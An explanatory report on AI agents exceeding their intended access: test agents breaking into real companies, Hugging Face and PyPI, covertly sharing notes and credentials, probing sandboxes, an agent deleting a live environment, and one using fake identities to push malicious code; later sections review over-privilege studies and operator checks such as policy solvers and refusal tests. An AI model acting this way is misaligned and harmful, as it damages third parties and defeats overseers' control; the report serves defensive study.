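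In a different exercise, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library from which most Python software is installed. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to get into the company's database. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 systems and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

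A better check on the invented name would have protected only the first of these companies. The open connection was common to every case.

### Months without an alarm

Anthropic looked for such incidents because OpenAI had disclosed one of its own, the Hugging Face breach described below, on 21 July 2026. Anthropic started reviewing its records on 23 July and stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day. It had identified the three incidents by 24 July and notified Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July. The earliest incident happened in April, about three months before.

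On 29 July, Irregular told OpenAI that OpenAI's models had done something similar in Irregular's tests. OpenAI's earlier disclosure about a different test environment had led to this report, by way of two other companies.

Anthropic's first review covered 141,006 runs in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. The three incidents involved six of those runs. But the list of runs to check was incomplete, because Anthropic had not known which environments were open to the internet. In August, its staff were assembling transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, when they found another batch of runs with internet access. That batch contained a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into other organisations' systems. SecurityWeek identifies Irregular as the partner in that case too.

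Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking, this time without relying on a list of open environments. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts for Claude to review. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity, though there may have been milder ones. Finding all four known cases is encouraging, but four is a small sample for judging how much the search missed.

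Almost nobody noticed the intrusions as they happened. By its July announcement, Anthropic had made contact with two of the three affected organisations, and neither had detected anything. PyPI's security systems automatically removed the malicious package, but PyPI had no part in the test.

Saltzer and Schroeder warned about this kind of unnoticed error. The unneeded internet connection did not interfere with anything, and the models stayed inside the simulation in the vast majority of runs.

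Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* gives another reason the intrusions were hard to detect. The logs of a hacking test are full of attacks by design, so ordinary monitoring tools flag most of what the agent is supposed to do. The real intrusions occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. This is a fair point about monitoring what agents do, but it is less persuasive about monitoring where they connect, because any successful connection to an outside address is a fault in a test meant to be sealed, however normal the attack looks.

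### One issue or several?

OpenAI (2026) described its Irregular case on 4 August. Its models had also been told they had no internet access, and the name of a fictional target again matched a real domain. A model broke into the real website and operated it with credentials it had found. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Meta said Irregular had incorrectly allowed internet access, after which one of Meta's models broke into a real company with the same name as a fictitious one. The New York Times' *How do you safely test ‘superhuman’ AI models?* reported that few details of the Meta case were available. Meta promised a full retrospective once it had all the facts.

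Irregular argues that these disclosures all concern one issue, which came from "a single evaluation scenario" and was fixed before Anthropic's announcement. Irregular's engineers had chosen a company name they believed was fictional, and their background check missed a little-known domain.

This account fits the OpenAI case, the Meta case and the runs with Opus 4.7. It doesn't fit everything Anthropic reported, because Anthropic says its first three incidents each involved a different fictional scenario. A faulty network setting shared by several scenarios may still have been the single underlying issue, but then the fault extended beyond one scenario and Irregular's detailed explanation covers only part of it.

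The Next Web's *Three labs, three breaches, one vendor* (2026) calls the common cause "a single point of failure" in how the industry tests its most advanced models. CyberScoop's *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents* reports that some in the cybersecurity community criticised the companies for failing to design their test environments securely. It also notes that Irregular gave few details of what it had fixed.

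In a statement quoted in Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026), Irregular stressed that this was not a "sandbox escape or a sophisticated cyber action". That is true, and an open connection is easier to close than an unknown software flaw. But it also means the agents needed no special ability to get out.

Irregular built the environments and bears the most direct responsibility for the open connection. The AI companies share the blame because they ran powerful models without the usual filters in an environment they had not confirmed was isolated. Cloud vendors publish a division of duties with their customers, but Anthropic's description of a misunderstanding suggests that it and Irregular had not clearly settled whether the tests should have internet access. Irregular considers controlled access essential for some realistic tests, so a customer could not safely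 assume that access was always off. Irregular now plans to document each test's setup more clearly with its customers, and Anthropic says it is approaching the fixes as if it alone were responsible.

It is harder to settle how much blame belongs to the models. Irregular wrote that the incident revealed nothing particularly notable about any model's behaviour. Anthropic initially gave a similar account, describing the incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of its models. In September it withdrew its strong claims about what the models had believed, and concluded that they had tended to dismiss good evidence that the internet was real. The Next Web's headline therefore overstates the case in claiming that the story "was never about the models". But Anthropic still believes none of the incidents would have occurred if the environments had been isolated as intended.

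### The package service at OpenAI

OpenAI's agents had no open internet connection. They were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws, in isolated environments on OpenAI's research systems. Some work on those systems required software packages, which normally come from public sites. To avoid connecting agents directly to those sites, OpenAI ran its own copy of Artifactory, software from JFrog that fetches and stores packages. Certain other research tasks also allowed agents to view web content through a controlled cache.

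Giving agents packages through a service that can reach the internet, when the agents themselves are not allowed to, is a common and sensible design, but it makes the service part of the boundary. If an agent can get the service to fetch something other than a package, the service becomes a confused deputy, using its own access to do what the agent is not allowed to do. OpenAI's outbound network controls blocked an agent's direct attempt to reach the internet, but the agent then got out through flaws in the package service, Artifactory.

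The credential for the service was a second weakness. Many workloads shared it by design, and it allowed more access than fetching packages required. OpenAI calls it a "reader" credential in its timeline of the incident, but agents could use it to leave files in Artifactory without exploiting any flaw. From May, they used those files to exchange notes. Agents that OpenAI was running separately, and that had no need to be in contact, could therefore share what they had learned, including credentials.

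OpenAI had several chances to notice before the breach:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents reached the internet through a flaw in Artifactory. Around then, an internal team saw some of the notes and some forbidden internet access |
| 26 June | Agents gained administrator control of Artifactory through another flaw |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym test, and on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
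| 4–6 July | Artifactory became unavailable. OpenAI found the compromise, rebuilt the service, removed the shared credential from new workloads and reported the flaw to JFrog |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resumed |
| 8 July | Agents reached the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face |
| 19 July | A monitoring alert led OpenAI to begin stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI connected its agents to the breach at Hugging Face |

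The June alert came two weeks before agents entered Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* describes this as a failure to act on warnings, and the record supports that. The monitoring worked, and the responders correctly traced the activity to a test. They may have been too ready to accept strange behaviour because it came from a hacking test, a difficulty Irregular also describes.

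OpenAI's repair in early July fixed the flaw that responders had found, but the agents still depended on a complicated service with access to the outside. When the tests resumed, the agents took about a day to get out again by another route.

The agents then found Hugging Face users' credentials that were already exposed online. Using these and flaws in Hugging Face's systems, they ran their own commands on 41 production servers, gained administrator-level access to part of the infrastructure and downloaded four private code repositories. They were apparently looking for the answers to the test. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, who spent six days at OpenAI investigating for METR, published their findings as *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

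Hugging Face detected the intrusion before OpenAI knew that its agents were involved. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported an attack by an autonomous AI system and said that the company did not know which model was behind it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer worried about its own data. The two companies linked the intrusion to OpenAI's agents on 20 July, when OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials.

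OpenAI took 12 days from the renewed internet access on 8 July to work out what its agents had done, and 55 days from the first access in May. Hugging Face had no reason to expect this attacker, but needed at most about five days from the start of the break-in. It did have an advantage, because an intruder's actions on a production server should look out of place, whereas OpenAI had asked its agents to hack.

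OpenAI concluded that blocking direct internet access was not enough when agents could reach shared services that had their own internet access. It lacked a second, independent network barrier that would hold if a supporting service failed, a reliable way to stop a suspicious test quickly, and a process for getting early signals to the right people. In early July, the leaders of incident detection and response did not know how significant the agents' notes were. OpenAI was also not monitoring the agents' written reasoning. It estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face.

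The flaws in Artifactory were enforcement flaws. Because OpenAI hosted the service itself, JFrog could not repair it centrally, the way Microsoft had repaired Entra ID for every customer. But OpenAI could inspect the service, take it offline and rebuild it, which a customer of a hosted service usually cannot do. Even with that control, this layer failed twice within two weeks.

### Amazon's coding agent

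Amazon's agent was doing ordinary maintenance, unlike the agents at Irregular and OpenAI, which had been told to hack something. The Financial Times reported that in mid-December 2025, AWS engineers let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, make certain changes to a system that customers used. According to The Standard's summary of the report, the agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment", which caused a 13-hour interruption.

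The Financial Times's sources described at least two outages involving AI tools. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* adds that the tools reportedly had the same permissions as a human operator, with no mandatory review by a colleague. A senior Amazon employee told the newspaper that the outages were "small but entirely foreseeable", according to The Stack.

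In a rebuttal quoted in part by Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, Amazon attributed the event to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". The interruption affected one service, which helps customers track their spending, in one of Amazon's 39 regions. According to the statement quoted by The Stack, an engineer had been using a role with broader permissions than expected, and no customer had inquired about the interruption. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false".

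Amazon and the newspaper disagree about whether there was a second outage, and the public evidence doesn't settle it. Their accounts of the December event are easier to reconcile than Amazon's tone suggests. If the role was too broad, then access control failed, as Amazon says, but the agent could still have chosen to delete the environment, as the newspaper says. In its explanation, Amazon in effect admits that the agent's actual boundary was wider than the intended one.

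Amazon also argues, correctly, that misconfigured access controls can cause an incident with any developer tool, with or without AI, but it understates what changes when an agent holds the role. A human engineer with excess permissions may never think of deleting a live environment to fix a problem, or may hesitate before doing so. An agent may choose that solution at once, as the one at PocketOS apparently did. A role that engineers have used for years without trouble may therefore not be safe for an agent. Amazon has since required peer review for access to production systems.

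AWS was both operator and vendor here, so it had better access to expertise on its permission system than any customer. Nothing in either account suggests that the authorization engine malfunctioned. It applied a role that somebody had made too broad or assigned to the wrong job. The case is consistent with the evidence that excess permissions are more common than vendor flaws, even among people who should know the system best.

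### Internet access given on purpose

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had an incident in the same month as OpenAI's breach, but AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the agents were attacking a simulated network and needed the internet to download tools, as a human attacker would. AISI had also disabled the filters against hacking.

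According to OpenAI, whose GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the models in the test, the prompt named the networks that agents were authorised to attack and several systems that were off limits, but did not explain which uses of the open internet were allowed. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took actions outside the exercise, and Mythos 5 was responsible for almost all of these actions. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press for its approval. A human maintainer refused, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

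AISI's network settings worked as chosen, so the network was not misconfigured. The limit that failed was a rule about what agents should do with their access, and no technical control enforced it. AISI says it had accepted this risk with earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved.

AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test machine on 28 July, three days after the unsanctioned activity began. The team running the test started reviewing the agent's actions within minutes, and AISI had stopped every run within an hour of the alert. This was far quicker than at Irregular, where months passed. AISI's staff already knew that the machine was online, so they didn't first have to discover that their understanding of the boundary was wrong. They were also somewhat fortunate, because the alert came from general security monitoring that happened to detect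 one kind of traffic. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the agents as they worked.

### How the cases compare

| Case | Layer relied on | Who ran it | Type of failure | Who detected it | Time to detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models at Irregular | Isolation of the test network | Irregular | Misconfiguration that left internet access on | Anthropic, by searching old transcripts | About three months for the earliest of the first three incidents, about seven for the fourth |
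| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Package service as a controlled way out | OpenAI, using JFrog's software | Enforcement flaws, made worse by a shared credential | Hugging Face detected the break-in; OpenAI later traced it to its agents | At most about five days for Hugging Face; 12 days for OpenAI from the renewed access, 55 from the first |
| Kiro | Permissions of an engineer's role | Amazon | Excess permission | Not stated | Not stated |
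| AISI | Instructions about what was in scope | AISI | No technical limit on the use of permitted access | AISI's security team | Three days |

The table leaves out the OpenAI and Meta cases at Irregular because the companies have not published enough dates to calculate a delay.

Detection time depends partly on what the agent did. People who use a live system notice when it is deleted. Copying data or using a stolen credential can leave everything running normally, and those intrusions took longest to find. The absence of outages caused by agents is therefore weak evidence that no agent has read things it should not have.

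These cases are also a poor guide to how many such incidents occur. Anthropic found its four because it keeps detailed transcripts and had the resources to search hundreds of millions of them, and its first search still missed one. A typical company that uses agents for office work may keep much less detailed records. Its agents may be far less likely to attack anything, since nobody has told them to hack, but if one did go outside its intended boundary, the company would be less likely to find out.

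### Investigations still under way

METR has agreed with Anthropic to investigate all four incidents independently. It has access to a wide range of transcripts and to employees, who may share confidential information. The investigation was initially set to last eight weeks, and Anthropic and METR can extend it. METR does not appear to have published any findings by 6 December 2026. Until it does, the public account of what Claude did in Irregular's environments comes mainly from Anthropic and Irregular, which both have reputations to protect.

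In October, the European Commission sent Anthropic and OpenAI requests for more information about the breaches and whether they had affected organisations in the EU. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could begin in December or slip to January. A Commission spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies.

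It is uncertain whether the EU's AI Act applies. The Act allows fines of up to 3% of a company's yearly sales, but it exempts research, and these agents were in tests. When the inquiry became public, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape a testing environment. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If the Commission takes that view and it survives a legal challenge, AI companies would have a legal reason to check for themselves that a test environment is isolated, even when another company runs it.

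## How likely is an agent to use access it was not meant to have?

Excess permissions are common among people partly because they seldom cause trouble. Parkinson and colleagues note that people do not use most of their excess permissions. An employee who could delete the payroll folder usually has no reason to, may not know it is possible, and would expect to be caught. An agent, by contrast, may receive a list of its tools at the start of every task, and fear of an audit does not deter it. The risk depends on how often an agent uses excess access in a single run and on how many runs its operator starts.

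### When a narrower tool would do

In *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026), Yang, Bu and colleagues gave agents 544 simulated tasks with six tools each. Any of the six could finish the task, but three had broader powers than the task needed. In one task, an agent has to record an employee's new manager. It can use the normal personnel system, which checks and logs the change, or write directly to the database and skip the checks. The first call to each of the three ordinary tools failed with a temporary error. Yang and colleagues counted a choice as over-privileged if the agent used one of the more powerful tools before trying all three ordinary ones.

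Six of the eleven models did this in more than 30% of tasks, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 did it in under 10%. The errors had a large effect, much as they did on the developer who added wildcards until an error went away. GPT-5.2 started with a powerful tool in only 5 tasks, but switched to one in 13 more after trying one ordinary tool and in another 35 after trying two.

These agents were allowed to use every tool, so the test measures carelessness more than disobedience. In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on eight models and added a note on each tool's privilege to its description. The notes cut over-privileged choices by up to half. However, many models then tried the ordinary tools only once before turning to a powerful one, although a second call to an ordinary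 tool would have worked. Adding an instruction to prefer the least privilege to the notes helped more. In the best case, the share of tasks finished without a powerful tool rose from 18.8% to 51.1%.

*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents stay within what a user has asked for. Its 286 tasks were based on 44 documented cases of agents overstepping. Each task left an unauthorised action open to the agent but could be completed without it. Agents took an unauthorised action in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. One agent, asked to find a sales target in its workspace, searched outside the workspace and read a private finance file.

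Agents can overstep their access without an attacker. In matched pairs of tasks, they overstepped in 23.5% of runs under ordinary pressures and in 17.6% when someone had planted malicious instructions. Zhang and colleagues modelled every task on a situation in which an agent had already overstepped, so their conclusion that a user can expect an agent to overstep in one of every five delegated tasks is too strong for everyday work.

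Kanchi (2026), in *Permitted but Unauthorized*, found conditions in which agents leave excess permissions unused. Two agents prepared separate software releases on one platform. Each could cancel the other's jobs, though its assignment covered only its own jobs. When the list of suggested actions omitted interfering with the other agent, none of the three models tested interfered in 624 episodes, even though the tool was available. When the list included interference and its benefit, and the agents were competing, Claude Sonnet 4.5 interfered in all 52 episodes.

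Two newer models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, interfered in none of 100 episodes. This is encouraging, but it is also consistent with a true rate of up to about 3%. An agent may therefore leave an excess permission alone until something draws attention to it, much as a person would. But Kanchi points out that agent software may list every possible action by default.

### When the permitted way is blocked

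Agents behave much worse when they cannot finish a task within the rules. After the 2026 incidents, Anthropic simulated this situation with an automated auditor that plays out the scenario and tries to provoke bad behaviour. One simulation was a hacking exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted targets. Anthropic counted an action as severely harmful if it involved something such as breaking into another company's system, planting malicious software or deceiving a person. Another set of simulations used ordinary software and data tasks that an agent could complete only by probing or breaking out of its sandbox, the isolated environment it runs in.

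| Model | Runs with a severely harmful action in the hacking exercise | Runs with an attempt to leave the sandbox in ordinary coding work |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

The figures for the hacking exercise come from 150 runs. In a third simulation, based on the Hugging Face breach, no production model carried out the attack, but a version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to cheat on tasks carried it out in 38% of runs.

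Sonnet 4.6 was among the most restrained models in the test by Yang and colleagues, where a narrower tool was always available. In Anthropic's test, however, it tried to leave the sandbox more often than any other model. The two tests differ in many ways, but the contrast suggests that a model's restraint on solvable tasks is a poor predictor of what it will do when it is stuck.

The percentages are probably higher than they would be in a fixed environment, because the auditor was trying to provoke the models. In every hacking run with a severely harmful action, the model had correctly concluded that something about the situation was fake. This makes the results weaker evidence about real systems, but they are still worrying because Mythos 5 reasoned the same way when it published a malicious package on the real internet.

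OpenAI's records show a similar effect outside a simulation. ExploitGym, the test its agents were taking before the Hugging Face breach, has 898 tasks, and OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them. Those 198 were 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in the notes they exchanged through the package service, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. Agents were also more likely to join the exchange when OpenAI allowed them more reasoning.

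Sometimes an agent exceeds its intended access because it cannot end its task. The early version of Opus 4.6 that broke into other organisations' systems had first accidentally made its own target unreachable. According to Anthropic, it tried to abort the task, but a fault in the test software prevented this. It tried to give up seven more times during the run.

Newer agents may also be more persistent. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that earlier models stopped and returned to the user when their environment blocked them, while a model built for long tasks often kept trying and sometimes looked for ways to act outside its sandbox. OpenAI paused internal use of the model, retrained it and added monitoring. OpenAI had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks after use resumed.

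### Why most runs stay in bounds

Even in hacking tests, nearly all agents stayed where they were supposed to. Irregular estimated that incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, but it did not publish the counts behind that estimate.

Released products also have safeguards that companies switch off for such tests. OpenAI measured how often its models compromised systems outside the ExploitGym exercise. In preliminary experiments, running the models with a released product's instructions and surrounding software could reduce that rate by a factor of more than 100. The figure is only a rough guide, because OpenAI does not give the underlying rates and names the product as ChatGPT in one place and as its coding tool Codex in another.

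Anthropic found that the filters against hacking in its released models would have blocked the first three of its incidents. A separate check in its coding tool, which reviews actions before they run, would probably have stopped two of them, but it would have blocked only 7% of the actions in the third. Filters against hacking may do little about ordinary excess permissions, because an agent that opens a payroll file with a valid role is not hacking.

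Clear instructions can make an agent much less likely to use access it was not meant to have. Anthropic replayed parts of the incident in which Opus 4.7 attacked a real company. The model acted against the company's site in about 69% of unaltered replays. Adding evidence that the company was real barely changed this rate. The rate fell to 23% when the site displayed a notice that access was not permitted, and to zero when the operator's message prohibited access. Mythos 5 was harder to deter and stopped only when Anthropic gave it unambiguous evidence that it was on the real internet.

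Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) advises testers to tell a model that it should not access the internet, instead of telling it that it has no access. The instruction still applies if a misconfigured environment makes the claim of no access false.

In tests by Zhang and colleagues, agents that asked the user something before finishing exceeded their authority in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for those that did not. The researchers did not control which agents asked, so the difference may partly reflect which tasks prompted questions.

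Records of everyday coding work give very different rates. *OpenAI uses GPT-5.4 to monitor AI agents, revealing misalignment risks* reports that OpenAI's monitor reviewed tens of millions of internal coding runs over about five months. About 1,000 conversations, fewer than 1 in 10,000, led to alerts of moderate severity, many of them from deliberate tests. No alerts reached the highest level.

By contrast, *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* examined 8,600 real sessions and found severe cases of agents evading monitors in around 2% of them, and misrepresenting success in about another 2%. Some of these agents had merged code into a project's main version without authorisation. The two sources may differ mainly in what they count as serious, and neither measures how often agents use excess permissions.

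### From one run to ten thousand

An incident that is unlikely in any one run can become likely over many runs. If the chance of an incident in one run is *p*, the chance of at least one incident in *n* independent runs is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, the same formula used earlier for faulty identities.

The 6 runs in 141,006 from Anthropic's first review are a rate of about 1 in 23,500. The table applies the formula to that rate, to Irregular's upper limit, and to one-hundredth of that limit. The last rate is a rough illustration of what production safeguards might achieve.

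| Chance per run | 100 runs | 1,000 runs | 10,000 runs | 100,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 6 in 141,006 | 0.4% | 4% | 35% | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

A company whose 200 employees each start ten agent tasks a day has 10,000 runs in a working week. Even if an agent used access it was not meant to have in only one run in a million, the company would have a 39% chance of at least one incident in a year of 250 working days.

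### Why the test rates do not transfer

Both measured rates of this behaviour are probably too high for ordinary work, such as summarising sales reports. They come from hacking tests run without the usual filters. Anthropic considers such tests unusually likely to produce the behaviour because they reward persistence and working around obstacles. The runs with incidents also involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work each, which gave the agents far more opportunity to misuse access than a ten-minute office task would.

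Other features of the data make the rates too low. The count of six leaves out the run that Anthropic's first search missed. It also covers only break-ins to real systems, so an agent that read a file it did not need is not counted. Zhang and colleagues found a rate of 19.2%, which suggests that milder oversteps are far more common, even if their tasks exaggerate the rate.

A further problem is that not all of the 141,006 runs necessarily had an open path to the internet. If only a tenth did, the rate among those would be about 1 in 2,350, and 10,000 such runs would have a 99% chance of at least one incident. An operator needs to separate two probabilities:

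P(incident) = P(excess access exists) × P(the agent uses it, given that it exists)

Anthropic's figure combines the probability that an agent has access it was not meant to have with the probability that it uses that access. For cloud roles, the earlier studies suggest that the first probability is near one half if nobody has reviewed the role. A role that is too broad stays too broad in every run until someone fixes it, so the second probability then determines the risk.

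Runs are not independent either. Counting the four attacks on the same company as one event lowers the chance of an incident in 10,000 runs from 35% to 19%. In an extreme case, 10,000 runs might consist of 100 tasks repeated 100 times each, where each task either always causes an incident or never does. With an average rate of 1 in 10,000, the chance of any incident would be 1%, but a task that caused one would do so in all 100 of its runs. Operators who give many agents the same task and role should expect failures to cluster.

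An operator cannot easily measure the rate with a small trial. If the true rate is 1 in 10,000, a trial of 1,000 runs has a 90% chance of showing no incidents. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) partly solves this by estimating how likely each query is to produce a bad response and extrapolating from the riskiest ones. When it used 900 samples to forecast the risk of misuse at 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. For an operator planning 10,000 runs, a tenfold error could mean the difference between a 10% and a 63% chance of an incident.

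## How can an operator check that a boundary holds?

An operator can more easily find out whether an agent has excess access than measure how often the agent would use it. The operator can analyse the policies, look at which permissions the agent has used, try forbidden actions with the agent's own credential, and repeat these checks as settings change.

### Asking a solver about every possible request

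*Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT*, by Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, describes Zelkova, an AWS tool that translates a policy into a logical formula. A solver, a program that looks for values that make a formula true, then works out whether any request could break a given rule. Searching the policy for wildcards would miss subtler faults, and nobody can test every possible request because a request could contain any of an unlimited number of file names.

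Suppose the role of the agent that summarises sales reports has a policy with two statements:

| | Effect | Action | Resource |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement 1 | Allow | `read` | `company-files/*` |
| Statement 2 | Deny | `read` | `company-files/payroll/*` |

The operator wants the agent to read reports and nothing else. Each statement, and the operator's intention, becomes a condition on the request:

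- A: the action is `read` and the resource begins with `company-files/`
- D: the action is `read` and the resource begins with `company-files/payroll/`
- I: the action is `read` and the resource begins with `company-files/reports/`

The policy permits a request if A is true and D is false. The operator therefore asks the solver for a request that the policy permits and the intention does not:

A ∧ ¬D ∧ ¬I

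Reading `company-files/contracts/lease.pdf` satisfies this formula, so the policy is too broad. The operator had thought of payroll but not contracts. If the operator narrows the first statement to `company-files/reports/*`, A and I become the same condition. The formula then requires that condition to be both true and false, so it has no solution. This holds for every possible file name, including names of files that don't exist yet.

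In a similar example from Backes and colleagues, a university's policy lets everyone read a course folder but denies students the exam answers. "Everyone" includes the general public, so anyone who isn't a student can read the answers.

The paper's other examples include two nearly identical policies for a message queue. Both let anyone send messages if the messages come from one named source. In one policy, the condition also counts as true when a request names no source, so anyone can send messages to the queue by leaving the source out. Both policies contain the same wildcard, so a check that only looked for wildcards could not tell them apart, but Zelkova classifies both correctly.

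Zelkova answered 99% of a million sampled questions within 160 milliseconds. It returns "unknown" if the solver runs out of time or the policy contains something it cannot handle. An operator who uses such a tool to approve an agent's permissions should treat "unknown" as a failure.

Analysing policies one at a time can give the wrong answer. Barnett and colleagues describe a role in one AWS account that tries to read a store in another. The store's policy grants access to the role's whole account without naming the role, and the role's own policy lets it read the store. On its own, the store's policy doesn't seem to allow the request, but AWS allows it because an account can pass its access on to its roles. An analyst can also make the opposite mistake by seeing that one policy allows a request and overlooking an explicit deny in another. Barnett and colleagues' tool models the policies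 together to avoid both errors.

### What AWS's analyser covers

Customers can use this kind of reasoning through IAM Access Analyzer. Its free version looks for resources shared with anyone outside a "zone of trust", which is the customer's account or organisation. An agent with a role in the customer's own account is inside that zone, so AWS treats its access as safe and doesn't report it. An operator could see no findings even though the agent has access to every payroll file.

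The paid analysis of internal access is closer to what the operator needs. The operator chooses resources to watch, and the analyser lists the roles and users that can reach them, taking into account identity and resource policies, permissions boundaries and organisation-wide policies. AWS does not list session policies among those the analyser evaluates, so an operator who uses one to narrow a role should not expect the findings to reflect it. The analysis covers six types of resource, including storage buckets and database tables. The operator can select the whole `company-files` bucket but not the payroll folder inside it.

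AWS also offers checks that an operator can run on a policy before using it. According to AWS, one tests whether an edited policy allows anything the old version did not, and another tests whether it allows access the operator has ruled out. An operator could run both whenever somebody edits an agent's role and block the change if either fails. This would catch the developer who adds wildcards to get rid of an error.

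Customers of other clouds may have fewer tools for this. *Quantifying Azure RBAC Wildcard Overreach* (2025) notes that researchers have studied AWS's policies extensively but Azure's very little. A customer can also build its own analyser. Stedi, a software company that stores data for other businesses, wanted to prove that its employees could never read its customers' data. It built a system to check its AWS policies using Z3, a solver from Microsoft (Jeon, Conijn and Tcholakov, 2023, *How Stedi Uses Automated Reasoning for Access Control Policy Verification*).

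Policy analysis gives the strongest result of any method here, but it only shows what the settings permit, not whether the vendor enforces them. It also applies only to the identity analysed, and an agent that finds somebody else's token can act under a different one. The operator has to supply the intended boundary, because a solver can't determine which files the agent needs.

### Removing permissions that the logs show as unused

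In usage analysis, the operator looks up which permissions the agent's role has used over some period and removes the rest. This is easy to automate and is a good way to find roles that nobody uses any more.

However, the logs leave out a lot. AWS's record of when an identity last used each action covers management operations, such as creating or deleting a resource, but not operations on the data itself, such as reading a stored file. An agent that summarises sales reports mostly reads files, so the record would omit most of what it does. The record also covers only access that the identity's own policies allow, so it omits any access that another team has granted through a policy on its own storage.

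Refused requests can mislead the operator too. AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer policy generation* describes a tool that drafts a policy from up to 90 days of logs, and those logs include requests that AWS denied. If AWS denied an agent's attempt to delete a database, the draft may still include permission to delete it. A person needs to review the draft before attaching it to the role.

The main difficulty is actions that are needed but rare. Suppose the agent compiles an annual report using a permission it needs for nothing else. A 90-day window chosen without regard to the report's date would miss the job about 75% of the time, and the operator would then remove a permission the agent needs. A window longer than a year would include the job, but the operator would also keep permissions for work that ended months ago.

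Google Cloud's *Overview of role recommendations* says that its recommendation tool uses machine learning to identify permissions that an identity will probably need even though it hasn't used them recently. This should reduce breakages, but it lets the agent keep unused permissions based on a guess. Temporary access is better for a job with a known date. Google Cloud's *Review and apply role recommendations for projects, folders, and organizations* suggests removing permanent access from people who rarely need it and letting them request it when they do. An operator could similarly grant an agent the extra permission on the day of the annual report and withdraw it afterwards.

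*Minimizing Privilege Assignment Errors in Cloud Services* (Sanders and Yue, 2018) describes a trade-off between the risk of granting too much and the effort of correcting a policy that grants too little. When a policy grants a human employee too little, the employee usually complains and someone quickly fixes it. Granting an agent too little can cause more trouble, because a blocked agent may look for a way around its limits. An operator who removes permissions should then watch for refused requests and stop the agent if it starts looking for workarounds.

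### Trying what should fail

In a refusal test, the operator attempts actions that the boundary should block. The test should use the agent's credential and run on the agent's machine, because an administrator testing from a laptop has a different identity and may be on a network that the policy treats differently. Testing on the agent's machine also covers anything else the agent could use there, such as a forgotten token in a file.

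For the sales agent, a first set of tests might look like this:

| Attempt | Expected result | What a different result would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Read a file in `reports` | Success | The credential or the test is broken, so the refusals below mean nothing |
| Read a dummy file planted in `payroll` | Refusal | The role or token covers too many folders |
| Overwrite a dummy file in `reports` | Refusal | The agent can write as well as read |
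| Change the role's own policy | Refusal | The agent can widen its own access |
| Contact an outside web address | No connection | The network is open |
| Repeat the forbidden actions with every other credential on the machine | Refusal | A forgotten token gives wider access |
| Request an outside address through each service the agent can reach | Refusal | A shared service offers a way out |

The dummy files are important because the forbidden action will succeed if the boundary is broken. A test that overwrites a real payroll file causes the harm it was meant to prevent. For the same reason, the test of the role's policy should attempt a harmless change that is easy to reverse.

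The operator should also check why each request failed, because an expired token, a misspelled file name or a service outage can block a request that the boundary would have allowed. AWS warns that a test may still be testing the old rule if it is run too soon after a permission change.

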